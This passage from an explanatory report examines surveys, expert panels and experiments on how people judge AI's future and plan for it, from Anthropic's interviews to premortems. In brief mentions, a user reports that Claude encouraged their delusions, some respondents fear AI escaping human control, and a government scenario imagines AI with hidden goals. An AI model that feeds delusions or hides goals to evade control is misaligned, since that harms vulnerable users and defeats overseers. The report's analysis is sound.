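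The definition of catastrophe is broad. If a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both just qualify, the scale in effect values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries do when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. An expert who expected a huge financial loss but no deaths could therefore give a high chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one area of harm, such as money, because it was easier to quantify. In a forecasting tournament they cite, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and the estimated chances for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

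The percentages are also experts' beliefs rather than observed frequencies. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about one in ten such days, but nobody has a record of many five-year periods with AI like today's. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent threshold. They find their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this offers limited reassurance, since a belief of 10 per cent would then be compatible with a forecast of 1 per cent.

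The researchers didn't ask for a combined figure, and readers can't calculate one from the separate figures because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone to make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent, but with overlapping risks it could be much lower.

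The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Some of the 272 volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Only a fifth of the 826 people whom the researchers invited, directly or through other participants, completed the survey. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

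The question's format also affects how risks rank. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth of the 24 risks by severity. None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covers people's ability to think for themselves, so experts who worried about people losing that ability had no obvious place to record their concern.

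Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The experts assigned most responsibility for AI risks to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI, which may suit a bank that mainly uses other companies' models. Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the analysis, and they have published the data for others to check.

### A panel that looked for disagreement

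Organisers of a classic Delphi study usually hope the answers will converge. Organisers of a policy Delphi assume the question has no single correct answer and try to bring out the range of views and the assumptions behind them. A policy Delphi therefore suits a ministry that wants to know what objections an AI law would face.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance in mid-2024 (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Of the 29 who took part, 22 answered the first round, 19 answered the second, and only 12 answered both. One person's answer could move a result by about five percentage points, so these figures are much less precise than those from the 272 experts.

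The researchers asked the panel to rate how likely and how desirable possible developments were. Most respondents (86 per cent) considered strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28 per cent considered them likely. Respondents also favoured citizens' panels on AI but did not expect them to happen. Yet when they had to rank priorities, they put citizen participation last. One expert explained that it mattered more to have governance bodies that participants could contribute to. A minister who saw only the desirability scores would have overestimated how much respondents would give up for citizens' panels.

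In the second round, 84 per cent of respondents considered money and staff for enforcement important to keeping the EU's AI Act effective as technology changed. Four-fifths also opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round came from industry. A panel with more company lawyers might well have answered differently.

Ojanen and colleagues let new people join in the second round and gave them only general findings from the first. They also asked new questions instead of inviting people to revise their answers. They did this to gather more views, but it means the study can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading other people's reasons.

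### Asking Claude users what they want

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews with 80,508 people from 159 countries, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed set of questions and wrote follow-ups based on the answers.

The question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude sorted each person's answer into a single category. The most common hope was to do better work (19 per cent), followed by personal growth or wellbeing and help with organising life (14 per cent each), and more free time (11 per cent). Only 9 per cent mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease, poverty or climate change. This may be partly because the words "for you" invite people to think of their own lives.

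The follow-up questions sometimes changed what people said they wanted. Many first mentioned productivity, but when Claude asked what that would allow them to do, they talked about their families. An office worker in Colombia valued finishing work faster because it left time to cook with their mother. A tick-box survey would probably have missed this. However, this wasn't deliberation, because participants didn't hear anyone else's views.

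Claude next asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. This time an answer could count in several categories, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common concern was unreliable answers (27 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy, and loss of human control over decisions (22 per cent each). About 7 per cent mentioned existential risk, such as AI escaping human control. Hopes and fears often went together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

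The participants already used Claude and chose to spend time talking about it, so they were not a random sample of humanity. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but that figure does not apply here. People who avoid AI, or who tried it and gave up, had no chance to answer, and a larger sample of the same kind would not include them. Anthropic acknowledges that active users have found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes first may have encouraged positive answers.

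Anthropic's role makes the results harder to judge. Its chatbot, Claude, asked the questions, sorted the answers and helped to choose the quotations. Some people may hesitate to criticise a chatbot while talking to it, or to criticise a company whose product they depend on. But the company published plenty of criticism of Claude, including one user's statement that it had encouraged their delusions. An outside team could reduce the doubt by sorting a sample of the interviews without using Claude and comparing the results.

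### Asking Americans who may not use AI

Anthropic also commissioned a survey, the Anthropic Public Record, that included people who don't use AI (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and ethnicity, then weighted the answers to match the population. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. Weighting doesn't correct for everything, however, and people who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't.

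Respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17:

- **Curing diseases** such as cancer or Alzheimer's: 48 per cent.
- **Helping people with disabilities:** 36 per cent.
- **Technological progress** and **making life easier:** 23 per cent each.

Respondents then rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Anthropic found that 64 per cent were at least "somewhat worried" about job losses, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52 per cent about misinformation.

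These percentages don't show that Americans fear job losses more than they want cures, because respondents could report worrying about all 20 harms but could choose only three of 17 hopes. The average hope therefore couldn't get more than about 18 per cent, which makes 48 per cent very high. Anthropic itself warns that the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

The survey also suggests what the Claude interviews may have missed. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't use AI at all, so interviewing only users will tend to understate that fear. How the question about hopes was asked probably matters even more. Curing disease topped the American list, but only 9 per cent of Claude users gave an answer in the category that includes it. Americans saw it on a list, and most people would tick a cure for cancer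 if offered it, while Claude users had to think of an answer themselves.

Some results were unwelcome to Anthropic, the survey's sponsor. Only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution listed, and 47 per cent put legal liability for those companies among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic slanted the results in its own favour. But the company decided which hopes and harms to list, and respondents couldn't choose any others.

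### Asking the world

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a regular international survey called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 participants in each round. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, the company Prolific recruits participants online, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. They answer questions, give reasons and vote on other people's reasons. The organisers call this deliberation, though it is much less thorough than deliberation in an assembly.

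The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises the seven survey rounds to the end of 2025. 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, but 53 per cent expected it to improve their community's wellbeing. While 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots, only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them.

The organisers describe the participants as a representative sample of the globe. One of their own staff has tested that description. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*:

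score = 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|

A sample that perfectly matches the world's population scores 1. If half the world lived in cities but 90 per cent of a sample did, the shares living in and outside cities would each be off by 0.4, and the sample would score 0.6.

Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. For combinations of country, gender and age, such as Nigerian women in their twenties, it averaged only 0.34. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 can't score more than about 0.79 on that measure, because there are more combinations than people. The actual samples had too many city dwellers and left out many groups.

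Researchers can give more weight to the few people they have from an underrepresented group, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that after such weighting, a typical round of 1,075 people is only about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 189. The margin of error rises from about three percentage points to seven. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies is large enough to remain clear despite this wider margin, but smaller gaps are not. Weighting also cannot supply the views of a group with no members in the sample.

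In the eighth round of the survey, the organisers asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how societies should share the wealth that AI creates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* states that the sample was not nationally representative, and 67 per cent of participants were under 35. Given a choice between two future societies, 52 per cent preferred one with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with a guaranteed income. But the guaranteed jobs came with shorter hours and better conditions, so the result doesn't show that people would rather keep the jobs they have. Only 27 per cent said their current job was a good one.

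Two other answers seem to contradict each other. Asked what they would want if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of participants chose free public services for their community and only 10 per cent chose cash. Yet when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that participants want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. This is plausible, since 56 per cent distrusted their government, but people may also have thought that a global fund is the wrong body to run a local clinic. In an assembly, members could have asked each other which they meant. A finance minister who saw the answers to only one of the two questions might design the wrong policy.

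*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) criticises AI companies for assuming that surveys can capture diverse perspectives and cultural context, and cites work by the Collective Intelligence Project as an example. Hadfield's figures support part of that criticism, but they also show that the organisation is willing to measure the weaknesses of its own work, which few organisations that run surveys on AI do.

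### Expert harms and public hopes

Researchers mostly ask experts about harms and seldom about hopes. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate 24 risks and no benefits. The European panel rated how desirable various policies were, but not what people should use AI for. The OECD's expert group is an exception, as it scored both benefits and risks. Public surveys cover both hopes and fears, but not in a way that allows them to be weighed against each other.

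The experts' and the public's lists are hard to combine because the two groups rated different items on different scales. The second most common fear among Americans was that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. The closest item on the experts' list may be overreliance, which ranked twentieth by severity. These surveys can't show whether the public is overestimating the danger or the experts' scale, which measures harm in deaths and dollars, is a poor way to measure it.

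The surveys also leave out the trade-offs a funder faces. In Anthropic's American survey, 44 per cent of respondents put "safety over growth" among the best ways to make AI benefit humanity, but growth wasn't what most of them had hoped for. Anthropic didn't report asking the harder question of how long they would wait for a cancer treatment while researchers tested the AI behind it. UKRI could ask experts and patients each to divide 100 points among faster diagnosis, more accurate tools, patient privacy and staff training. It could then see where the two groups disagree and ask an assembly to work out why.

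### From an answer to a decision

UKRI's directors might read in a survey that Americans want AI to cure diseases, and then decide to fund medical AI. Their decision would match the survey, but the survey would not necessarily have influenced it, since they were already considering funding medical AI.

Anthropic's account of its interviews shows how hard it is to tell whether public views influenced a company's decisions or only matched them. Anthropic writes that the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but in its report on the interviews it says that they "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing" and raised new questions for research. The new questions are better evidence of influence than the support for existing work, though the influence was on Anthropic's research and not on its product. The next round of interviews was to examine whether Claude improves people's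 wellbeing over time. Anthropic also published proposals for AI laws that resemble what Americans said they wanted, such as independent safety testing, but it doesn't say that the survey led to them.

Other organisers can ask decision-makers for a commitment before collecting any answers. The Collective Intelligence Project invites companies and governments to become "committed audiences", which promise to take the public's views into account. Neither this promise nor the European Commission's promise to let citizens' recommendations inform its work obliges anyone to change a decision.

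UKRI could find out more by recording its provisional budget before the survey results arrive, and which results would change it. If it had planned to spend £30 million on diagnostic tools and £10 million on testing them, then swapped the two amounts after patients ranked accuracy above speed, outsiders would have good reason to think the survey had influenced the budget. They would still need to check for other causes, such as a scandal over a faulty tool in the meantime.

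## Experiments on whether picturing the future changes choices

If UKRI's budget changed after the directors read a survey, something else could have caused the change. To rule this out, experimenters randomly assign people to picture the future or not, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike. The best-known experiments come from Japan and concern money, taxes and rice. American researchers have tested scenarios on transport planners, and psychologists have studied the effects of imagining an obstacle or a failure.

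### A player who speaks for people not yet born

People who will be born in 2060 can't take part in today's decisions about AI. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed that someone at meetings represent an "imaginary future generation". *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology.

The students played in groups of three. Five groups made up a chain, and each group stood for one generation. The first group had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and its members shared the sum they chose. If they took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. Otherwise, the amounts stayed the same.

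| Yen received by each group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every group takes the larger sum | 3,600 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Every group takes the smaller sum | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 13,500 |

A group always earns 900 yen more by taking the larger sum, and later groups cannot reward or punish it, so its only reason to take the smaller sum is concern for those later groups.

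In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group was chosen by card draw to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. This person was still paid from the group's own money, so arguing for later groups could reduce their pay. The other five chains had no such negotiator. Of the groups with a negotiator, 60 per cent (21 of 35) made the sustainable choice, compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) of those without one. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 56, and Kamijo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.019.

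That *p*-value probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 choices weren't independent. Chains with speakers averaged 3.0 sustainable choices out of five, and the others averaged 1.4. If each chain counts as a single observation, randomly reassigning the 12 chains to the two conditions produces a gap at least that wide about 5 per cent of the time.

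The speakers seem to have affected the other players too. Just before the group decided, 54 per cent of the ordinary members in groups with a speaker favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of members in groups without one. The speaker made little difference when all three members were "prosocial" students, identified by a questionnaire as tending to prefer fair outcomes to larger gains for themselves. In the remaining groups, 13 of the 21 with a speaker chose the sustainable option, and none of the nine without a speaker did.

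Kamijo and colleagues suspect they may have overestimated the effect. Their students took instructions from professors in a society where people are sensitive to norms, so they may have felt they had to play the part with conviction.

### Persuasion or an extra vote

A speaker for the future can change a group's choice by persuading the others or by adding a vote. Suppose each student independently has a 28 per cent chance of favouring the sustainable option. A majority of three students will then favour it about 19 per cent of the time. If one of the three always votes for it, only one of the other two has to agree, so it wins about 48 per cent of the time even if the speaker persuades nobody.

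A larger study of Japanese fiscal policy suggests that the extra vote can account for most of the effect. Hiromitsu (2018), in *Consideration of keys to solving problems in long-term fiscal policy*, recruited 447 unpaid participants, from teenagers to people in their seventies, at a high school, four universities and five offices. They imagined a country much like Japan and chose between two budgets. Under one, the sales tax stayed at 10 per cent until 2045 and then rose to 25 per cent. Under the other, it rose to 20 per cent at once and stayed there. Pensions and other taxes followed a similar pattern, so the first budget postponed the burden that the second spread over time.

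Participants chose individually and then discussed the budgets for ten minutes in groups of about three. In 65 of the 148 groups, a randomly selected member had to pretend to be someone living in 2046. Of these groups, 87.7 per cent chose the early tax rise, compared with 72.3 per cent of the others. The 15-point gap has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 28 points.

Before any discussion, 71.6 per cent of the individuals already preferred the early rise. Ordinary discussion therefore left overall support almost unchanged. The speakers rarely won over a group that opposed the early rise. Counting everyone in the role as a supporter of the early rise, Hiromitsu found that only one group with a speaker began with a majority against it and ended up choosing it, while four began with a majority for it and ended up postponing it. He concludes that support grew mainly because the role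 added an advocate.

An AI panel would probably hear the same arguments that helped persuade groups to postpone. Some participants expected growth or new technology to make the future richer than forecast. Others said that nobody can know what future people will value. Participants whose briefing showed what each budget would cost them personally were 13 percentage points less likely to choose the early rise. This effect is nearly as large as that of adding a speaker, and an organiser could cause it just by including or leaving out one set of figures.

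An extra vote has some value, since people who aren't born yet have none. But a government that wants to use this method should understand that it may be changing who has a say, not how well anyone reasons. The size of the group also matters, since one speaker is a third of a group of three but only a fifteenth of a committee of 15.

Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, analyzed recordings of the discussions in Kamijo's 60 groups. Because they studied the same groups, their results can't confirm the first experiment. Trained coders counted the reasons students gave for or against considering later groups, along with their reactions to earlier groups. They found 196 of these in the 35 groups with a speaker and 83 in the 25 groups without one, or 5.6 and 3.3 per group. The speakers apparently broadened the discussion, which an extra vote alone wouldn't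 do.

The researchers also looked for "neutral icebreakers", people who opened the discussion without taking a side. Among groups without a speaker for the future, 5 of 14 with an icebreaker made the sustainable choice, compared with 2 of 11 without one. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the researchers did not assign icebreakers at random. Icebreakers made no visible difference in groups with a speaker for the future, where 10 of 17 with an icebreaker and 11 of 18 without one made the sustainable choice.

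### Judging rice policy from 2053

A more recent experiment asked people to judge the present as if looking back on it from the future. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, recruited 153 members of a Japanese internet panel. Participants read about four policies for Japan's rice production, which has fallen by over 40 per cent since 1970. The policies ranged from accepting the decline (option 1) to overhauling the whole system (option 4).

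Participants then met online in teams of up to four for half an hour. Half the teams discussed which policy was best to choose in 2023. The others imagined living in 2053 and discussed which policy they wished people had chosen 30 years earlier. These teams had to begin every statement with "Now, in 2053". To practise, they first spent ten minutes writing messages to people in the 1980s about whether record-rental shops would help or harm the music industry. Afterwards, all participants answered individually, as themselves in the present.

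Nakagawa and colleagues report that the teams in 2053 preferred more far-reaching policies, with an odds ratio of 2.12 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 4.04). This means that their odds of choosing a higher-numbered option were about twice those of the other teams. But the two sets of people already differed before they had talked to anyone:

| Number of people preferring | 2053 teams, before | 2053 teams, after | 2023 teams, before | 2023 teams, after |
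|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option 1 (accept the decline) | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 13 |
| Option 3 | 23 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| Option 4 (overhaul the system) | 40 | 50 | 31 | 35 |

The regression behind the odds ratio adjusts for sex, age and concern for younger people, but not for participants' initial preferences. In the 2053 teams, 18 people moved towards a bolder option and seven moved away from one, a net shift of 11. The net shift was also 11 in the 2023 teams, where 19 moved towards a bolder option and eight moved away. Option 4 gained ten supporters in the 2053 teams and four in the 2023 teams, so imagining 2053 may have had some effect. But most of the reported difference seems to have existed before the exercise began.

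The briefing also made the choice easier than it would be in real life. It rated the four policies on how well they would preserve rice culture, the environment and food security in 2053. Option 4 got the top rating on all three, so anyone who took the perspective of 2053 seriously knew which policy to pick. Kamijo's students knew as well, because the rules of the game specified how each choice would affect later groups.

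Nobody can give an AI panel such a list. One speaker for the people of 2056 might argue for caution because an accident could leave them without a future, while another might argue for speed because a delay would deny millions of them a cure. The experiments suggest that a speaker can make a group give more weight to future people, but they don't show that a speaker helps the group work out what would be good for those people when that is disputed. UKRI could appoint two speakers with opposite fears, though none of these experiments tested that.

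Kamijo's team has also used the method in local districts in Japan, where organisers ask some residents to act as the future generation and others to speak for the present, and the two groups work out a vision for the district together. In 2019, Keishiro Hara and colleagues published work on using imaginary future generations in municipal planning, which Nakagawa and colleagues cite as an example of stakeholders discussing a desired future from the point of view of the people who would live in it. Such workshops could show whether ordinary residents are willing to play the role. To find out whether the role changes a plan, organisers would also need comparable districts that plan without it.

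Saijo is an author of the student experiment, the re-analysis and the rice study, and he commented on the fiscal study. Researchers outside his circle and outside Japan would need to repeat the work before a government could rely on it.

### What scenarios did to transport planners

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied practitioners rather than students or survey panels. They held one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The participants included company heads, freight managers and government planners, and each agency wanted their advice on what to build over the next 30 years.

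A few days beforehand, the experts said which investments they would recommend and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Experts with the same scenario spent the morning discussing it and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, then answered the original questions again. After lunch they heard from the groups with other scenarios and answered once more.

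Phadnis and colleagues found that scenarios made people neither more nor less confident on average, although advocates of scenario planning often say that it cures overconfidence. At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 1 means certainty, though 198 of 285 individual judgements changed in some way. Of two earlier experiments with students, one found that scenarios lowered confidence and the other found that they raised it.

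Judgements tended to change in line with the expert's own scenario. After the morning session at the port, 47 per cent of all changed judgements had become more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent less favourable. When the investment had done well in the expert's scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements (39 of 62) became more favourable. When it had done badly, 69 per cent (48 of 70) became less favourable. In each case, that is about ten more judgements than expected from the overall rate. Experts who had been completely certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent overall.

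The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everybody's advice. Some answers would probably have changed even if the experts had just filled in the questionnaire twice, without a workshop in between. The researchers also used the votes of the same experts whose opinions they were tracking to classify investments as useful or wasteful, so the experts may partly have been staying consistent with what they had said that morning. These problems make the size of the pattern uncertain, though neither explains all of it.

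Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore influence the advice without arguing for anything. Suppose UKRI gave its advisers only "Take-Off", the British government's scenario of very capable AI with hidden goals. They would probably favour off switches more, and campaigns to win patients' trust less. If they were given only "Slow Burn", in which the public turns against medical AI, those preferences might be reversed. Either way, the advisers would feel that they had reached their own conclusions.

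A single vivid scenario can apparently sway a real decision. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios, and that one, "Brave New World", convinced the company's managers to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. This is an anecdote, and the managers may have had other reasons, but it is the kind of effect we would expect given the workshop results.

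An organiser can reduce the danger by letting people who disagree about AI each contribute a scenario and having every participant work through all of them. Asking participants for their recommendations beforehand, as the researchers did, would also show whose views each scenario had changed.

Seeing several scenarios also moved experts at the federal agency toward more flexible investments. The 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from approving specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. Support for specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while support for the second most flexible choice rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The questionnaire pointed out which choices were more flexible, which may have contributed to the shift. For UKRI, the equivalent would be to commit money to diagnosis but leave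 some of it unallocated until the first trials produce results.

### Imagining a wish and then its obstacles

The exercises so far ask people to picture a future, but not to consider what could stop them from getting what they want. In mental contrasting, a person imagines a wish coming true and then thinks about the main obstacle in the way. Gabriele Oettingen, a German psychologist, developed the method after finding that people who only daydream about success tend to put in less effort. After the exercise, people who expect to succeed commit more firmly to their wish, while those who don't are more likely to postpone it or give it up.

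Psychologists often add a plan in the form "if this obstacle arises, then I will do that". A UKRI director might wish for faster diagnosis, realise that hospitals can't spare staff for trials, and decide that if a hospital is short of staff, the grant will pay for a temporary nurse.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 samples totalling 15,907 people. The participants had goals such as exercising more, passing exams or managing their time, and the control groups did everything except the mental contrasting with implementation intentions. The average effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' averages, was 0.336 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*; 95 per cent confidence interval 0.229 to 0.443).

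Studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated an effect size of 0.242. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who did the exercise would do better than about 60 per cent of those who didn't.

Even that estimate may be too high. Two studies of online courses supplied 13,909 of the participants, and their effects were only 0.09 and 0.06, with confidence intervals that include zero. The remaining 22 samples averaged about 90 people each, and many relied on participants' own reports of how they had done. The two large studies also had students work through a document on their own, and across the meta-analysis, documents had a smaller effect (0.277) than sessions with an experimenter (0.465). A facilitated meeting is more like a session with an experimenter, but emailing the exercise to a ministry would probably have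 little effect.

The if-then plan may not add much. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of health studies by Cross and Sheffield, in which mental contrasting had an effect of 0.28 after up to four weeks, with or without the plan. Contrasting alone had an effect of 0.38 after up to three months.

Mental contrasting is the exercise in this literature that comes closest to pairing an ideal with its risks, and participants think about the wish first. But no control group considered obstacles before wishes, so the meta-analysis doesn't show which order is better. It also measures whether people achieved goals they already had. A panel on the direction of AI has to decide which goals to adopt, for other people as well as for itself, and members may disagree about whether something is an obstacle or a reason to stop. At most, the evidence suggests that officials who contrast an agreed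 aim with its obstacles will be somewhat more likely to achieve it.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has been a disaster. Everyone privately writes down possible reasons for the failure, including ones that would normally seem impolite to mention, then takes turns reading them out. The leader uses the list to strengthen the plan.

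In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it. Klein cited the experiment in support of the method, writing that imagining an event as having already happened made people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result, because the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

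Later studies came closer to testing quality. Collins reports that Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the dangers that had surprised planners in the real case behind the exercise. This is the most encouraging result for anyone planning AI projects, because the participants were professionals and the judges had a historical record to compare with, but the sample was small, with at most 25 teams.

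How much a premortem helps also depends on what it is compared with. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, describes two experiments. In the first, 52 US Army cadets completed six field exercises in teams, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. They committed fewer fouls when they used the premortem, and took no longer. In the second, 72 people evaluated an engineering plan using either a premortem or a worst-case exercise, and there was no significant difference in how many reasons and solutions they produced. Much of the benefit may come from looking hard for problems, whichever method a team uses.

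Premortems also make people less confident. Collins describes a study in which 178 students evaluated a plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. After they had thought of solutions, their confidence recovered more than with the other methods.

Lower confidence isn't always useful, however. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined doing well. But they also put more of the blame on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more than the others to improve their results.

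Staff at an AI laboratory could easily do the same. When they imagine that their model has caused a disaster, they may blame hackers, a reckless competitor or a slow regulator, and leave their own release plan unchanged. Gandhi tested individuals rather than teams, and colleagues working together might catch one another's excuses. A facilitator could also ask staff to name at least one cause that the laboratory could have prevented, and a change to the plan that would prevent it.

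Premortems complement a risk catalogue. A catalogue reminds UKRI's directors that software may work less well for some ethnic groups, and a premortem might lead them to notice that few members of those groups live near any of their trial hospitals. But a premortem starts from a plan, so it is more useful for improving a direction people have already chosen than for choosing one.

### From small experiments to laboratories and governments

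Holding back in Kamijo's game cost each student about 300 yen (roughly $2.40 at the time), and some said in the discussions that such a small sum didn't matter. A laboratory that delays a model risks far more, and its managers have to answer to people who never took part in the exercise. Hiromitsu's participants gave up nothing, since their taxes were imaginary, but support for the early rise still fell when they saw what it would cost them. The willingness to make sacrifices is therefore the result least likely to hold in a company under competitive pressure. It is more likely to hold at a public funder, which doesn't face that pressure.

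The use of student participants is probably less of a problem for the findings about attention. Engineers with long experience found more risks with a premortem, and senior transport planners changed their recommendations after a single scenario. Experts on AI may be harder to sway than these planners, since many have held firm views about AI's future for years and the most certain planners changed least.

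The mental-contrasting studies tracked whether people reached their goals, in some cases for up to three months. Most of the other experiments measured the outcome the same day, after a single session. Nakagawa's team didn't check whether the preference for bold policies lasted, and Phadnis's team recorded what experts recommended but not what the agencies later built. A laboratory revises its plans many times during a project, so an effect that fades within a week would barely matter. Repeating the exercise regularly could strengthen the effect, or it could make the exercise a routine that nobody takes seriously.

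None of these experiments tested the whole process, in which people describe the outcomes they want and examine how each could go wrong before a laboratory, funder or government makes a real decision about AI. Each covers part of that process. The transport workshops dealt with real investments but had no control group. The student game had a control group and real payments, but the choice was artificial.

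A funder could run a better test with its own grant panels. It would give every panel the same proposals and the same sum of real money. Half the panels, chosen at random, would first agree on desired outcomes and imagine how each might fail. The others would spend the same time discussing the proposals in the usual way, so that extra time couldn't explain any difference. Before starting, the funder would state what it would measure, such as whether a panel put at least a third of the money into testing.

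The main difficulty would be getting enough panels. If the exercise raised the share of such panels from 28 to 60 per cent, as in Kamijo's game, the funder would need about 37 panels of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the share rose only from 72 to 88 per cent, as in the fiscal study, the funder would need about 105 of each, and several funders would probably have to pool their panels.

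## Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll also compares people who deliberate with people who don't, but it involves hundreds of participants and real policy questions. The organisers survey both groups before and after the event. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polling, and ran the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). His Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run several on AI, mostly with companies that sell it.

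Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals written by the organisers, usually on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations. Rating set proposals makes the results easy to compare, but it gives whoever writes the proposals a lot of power.

### From the first survey to the second

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll on chatbots that Meta ran with the lab in October 2023. It had six stages:

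1. The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would join an online discussion.
2. About 5,500 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, chosen at random, and put the other 1,502 in a control group.
3. Those invited received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
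4. Participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers and nudged quiet people to talk.
5. Each group drafted questions, and a panel of experts who disagreed with one another answered them.
6. Participants and the control group took the survey again.

A deliberative poll normally starts with a random sample of the population, but YouGov drew on its opt-in online panels, and only about 9 per cent of those surveyed deliberated. Chang and colleagues call the results generalisable to each country's population. That claim is too strong, because weighting the answers doesn't correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

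### What the control group rules out

If support for a proposal rose by 10 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, the organisers would attribute the other 6 points to the event. The comparison removes the effects of news that everyone heard between the surveys and of answering the same questions twice.

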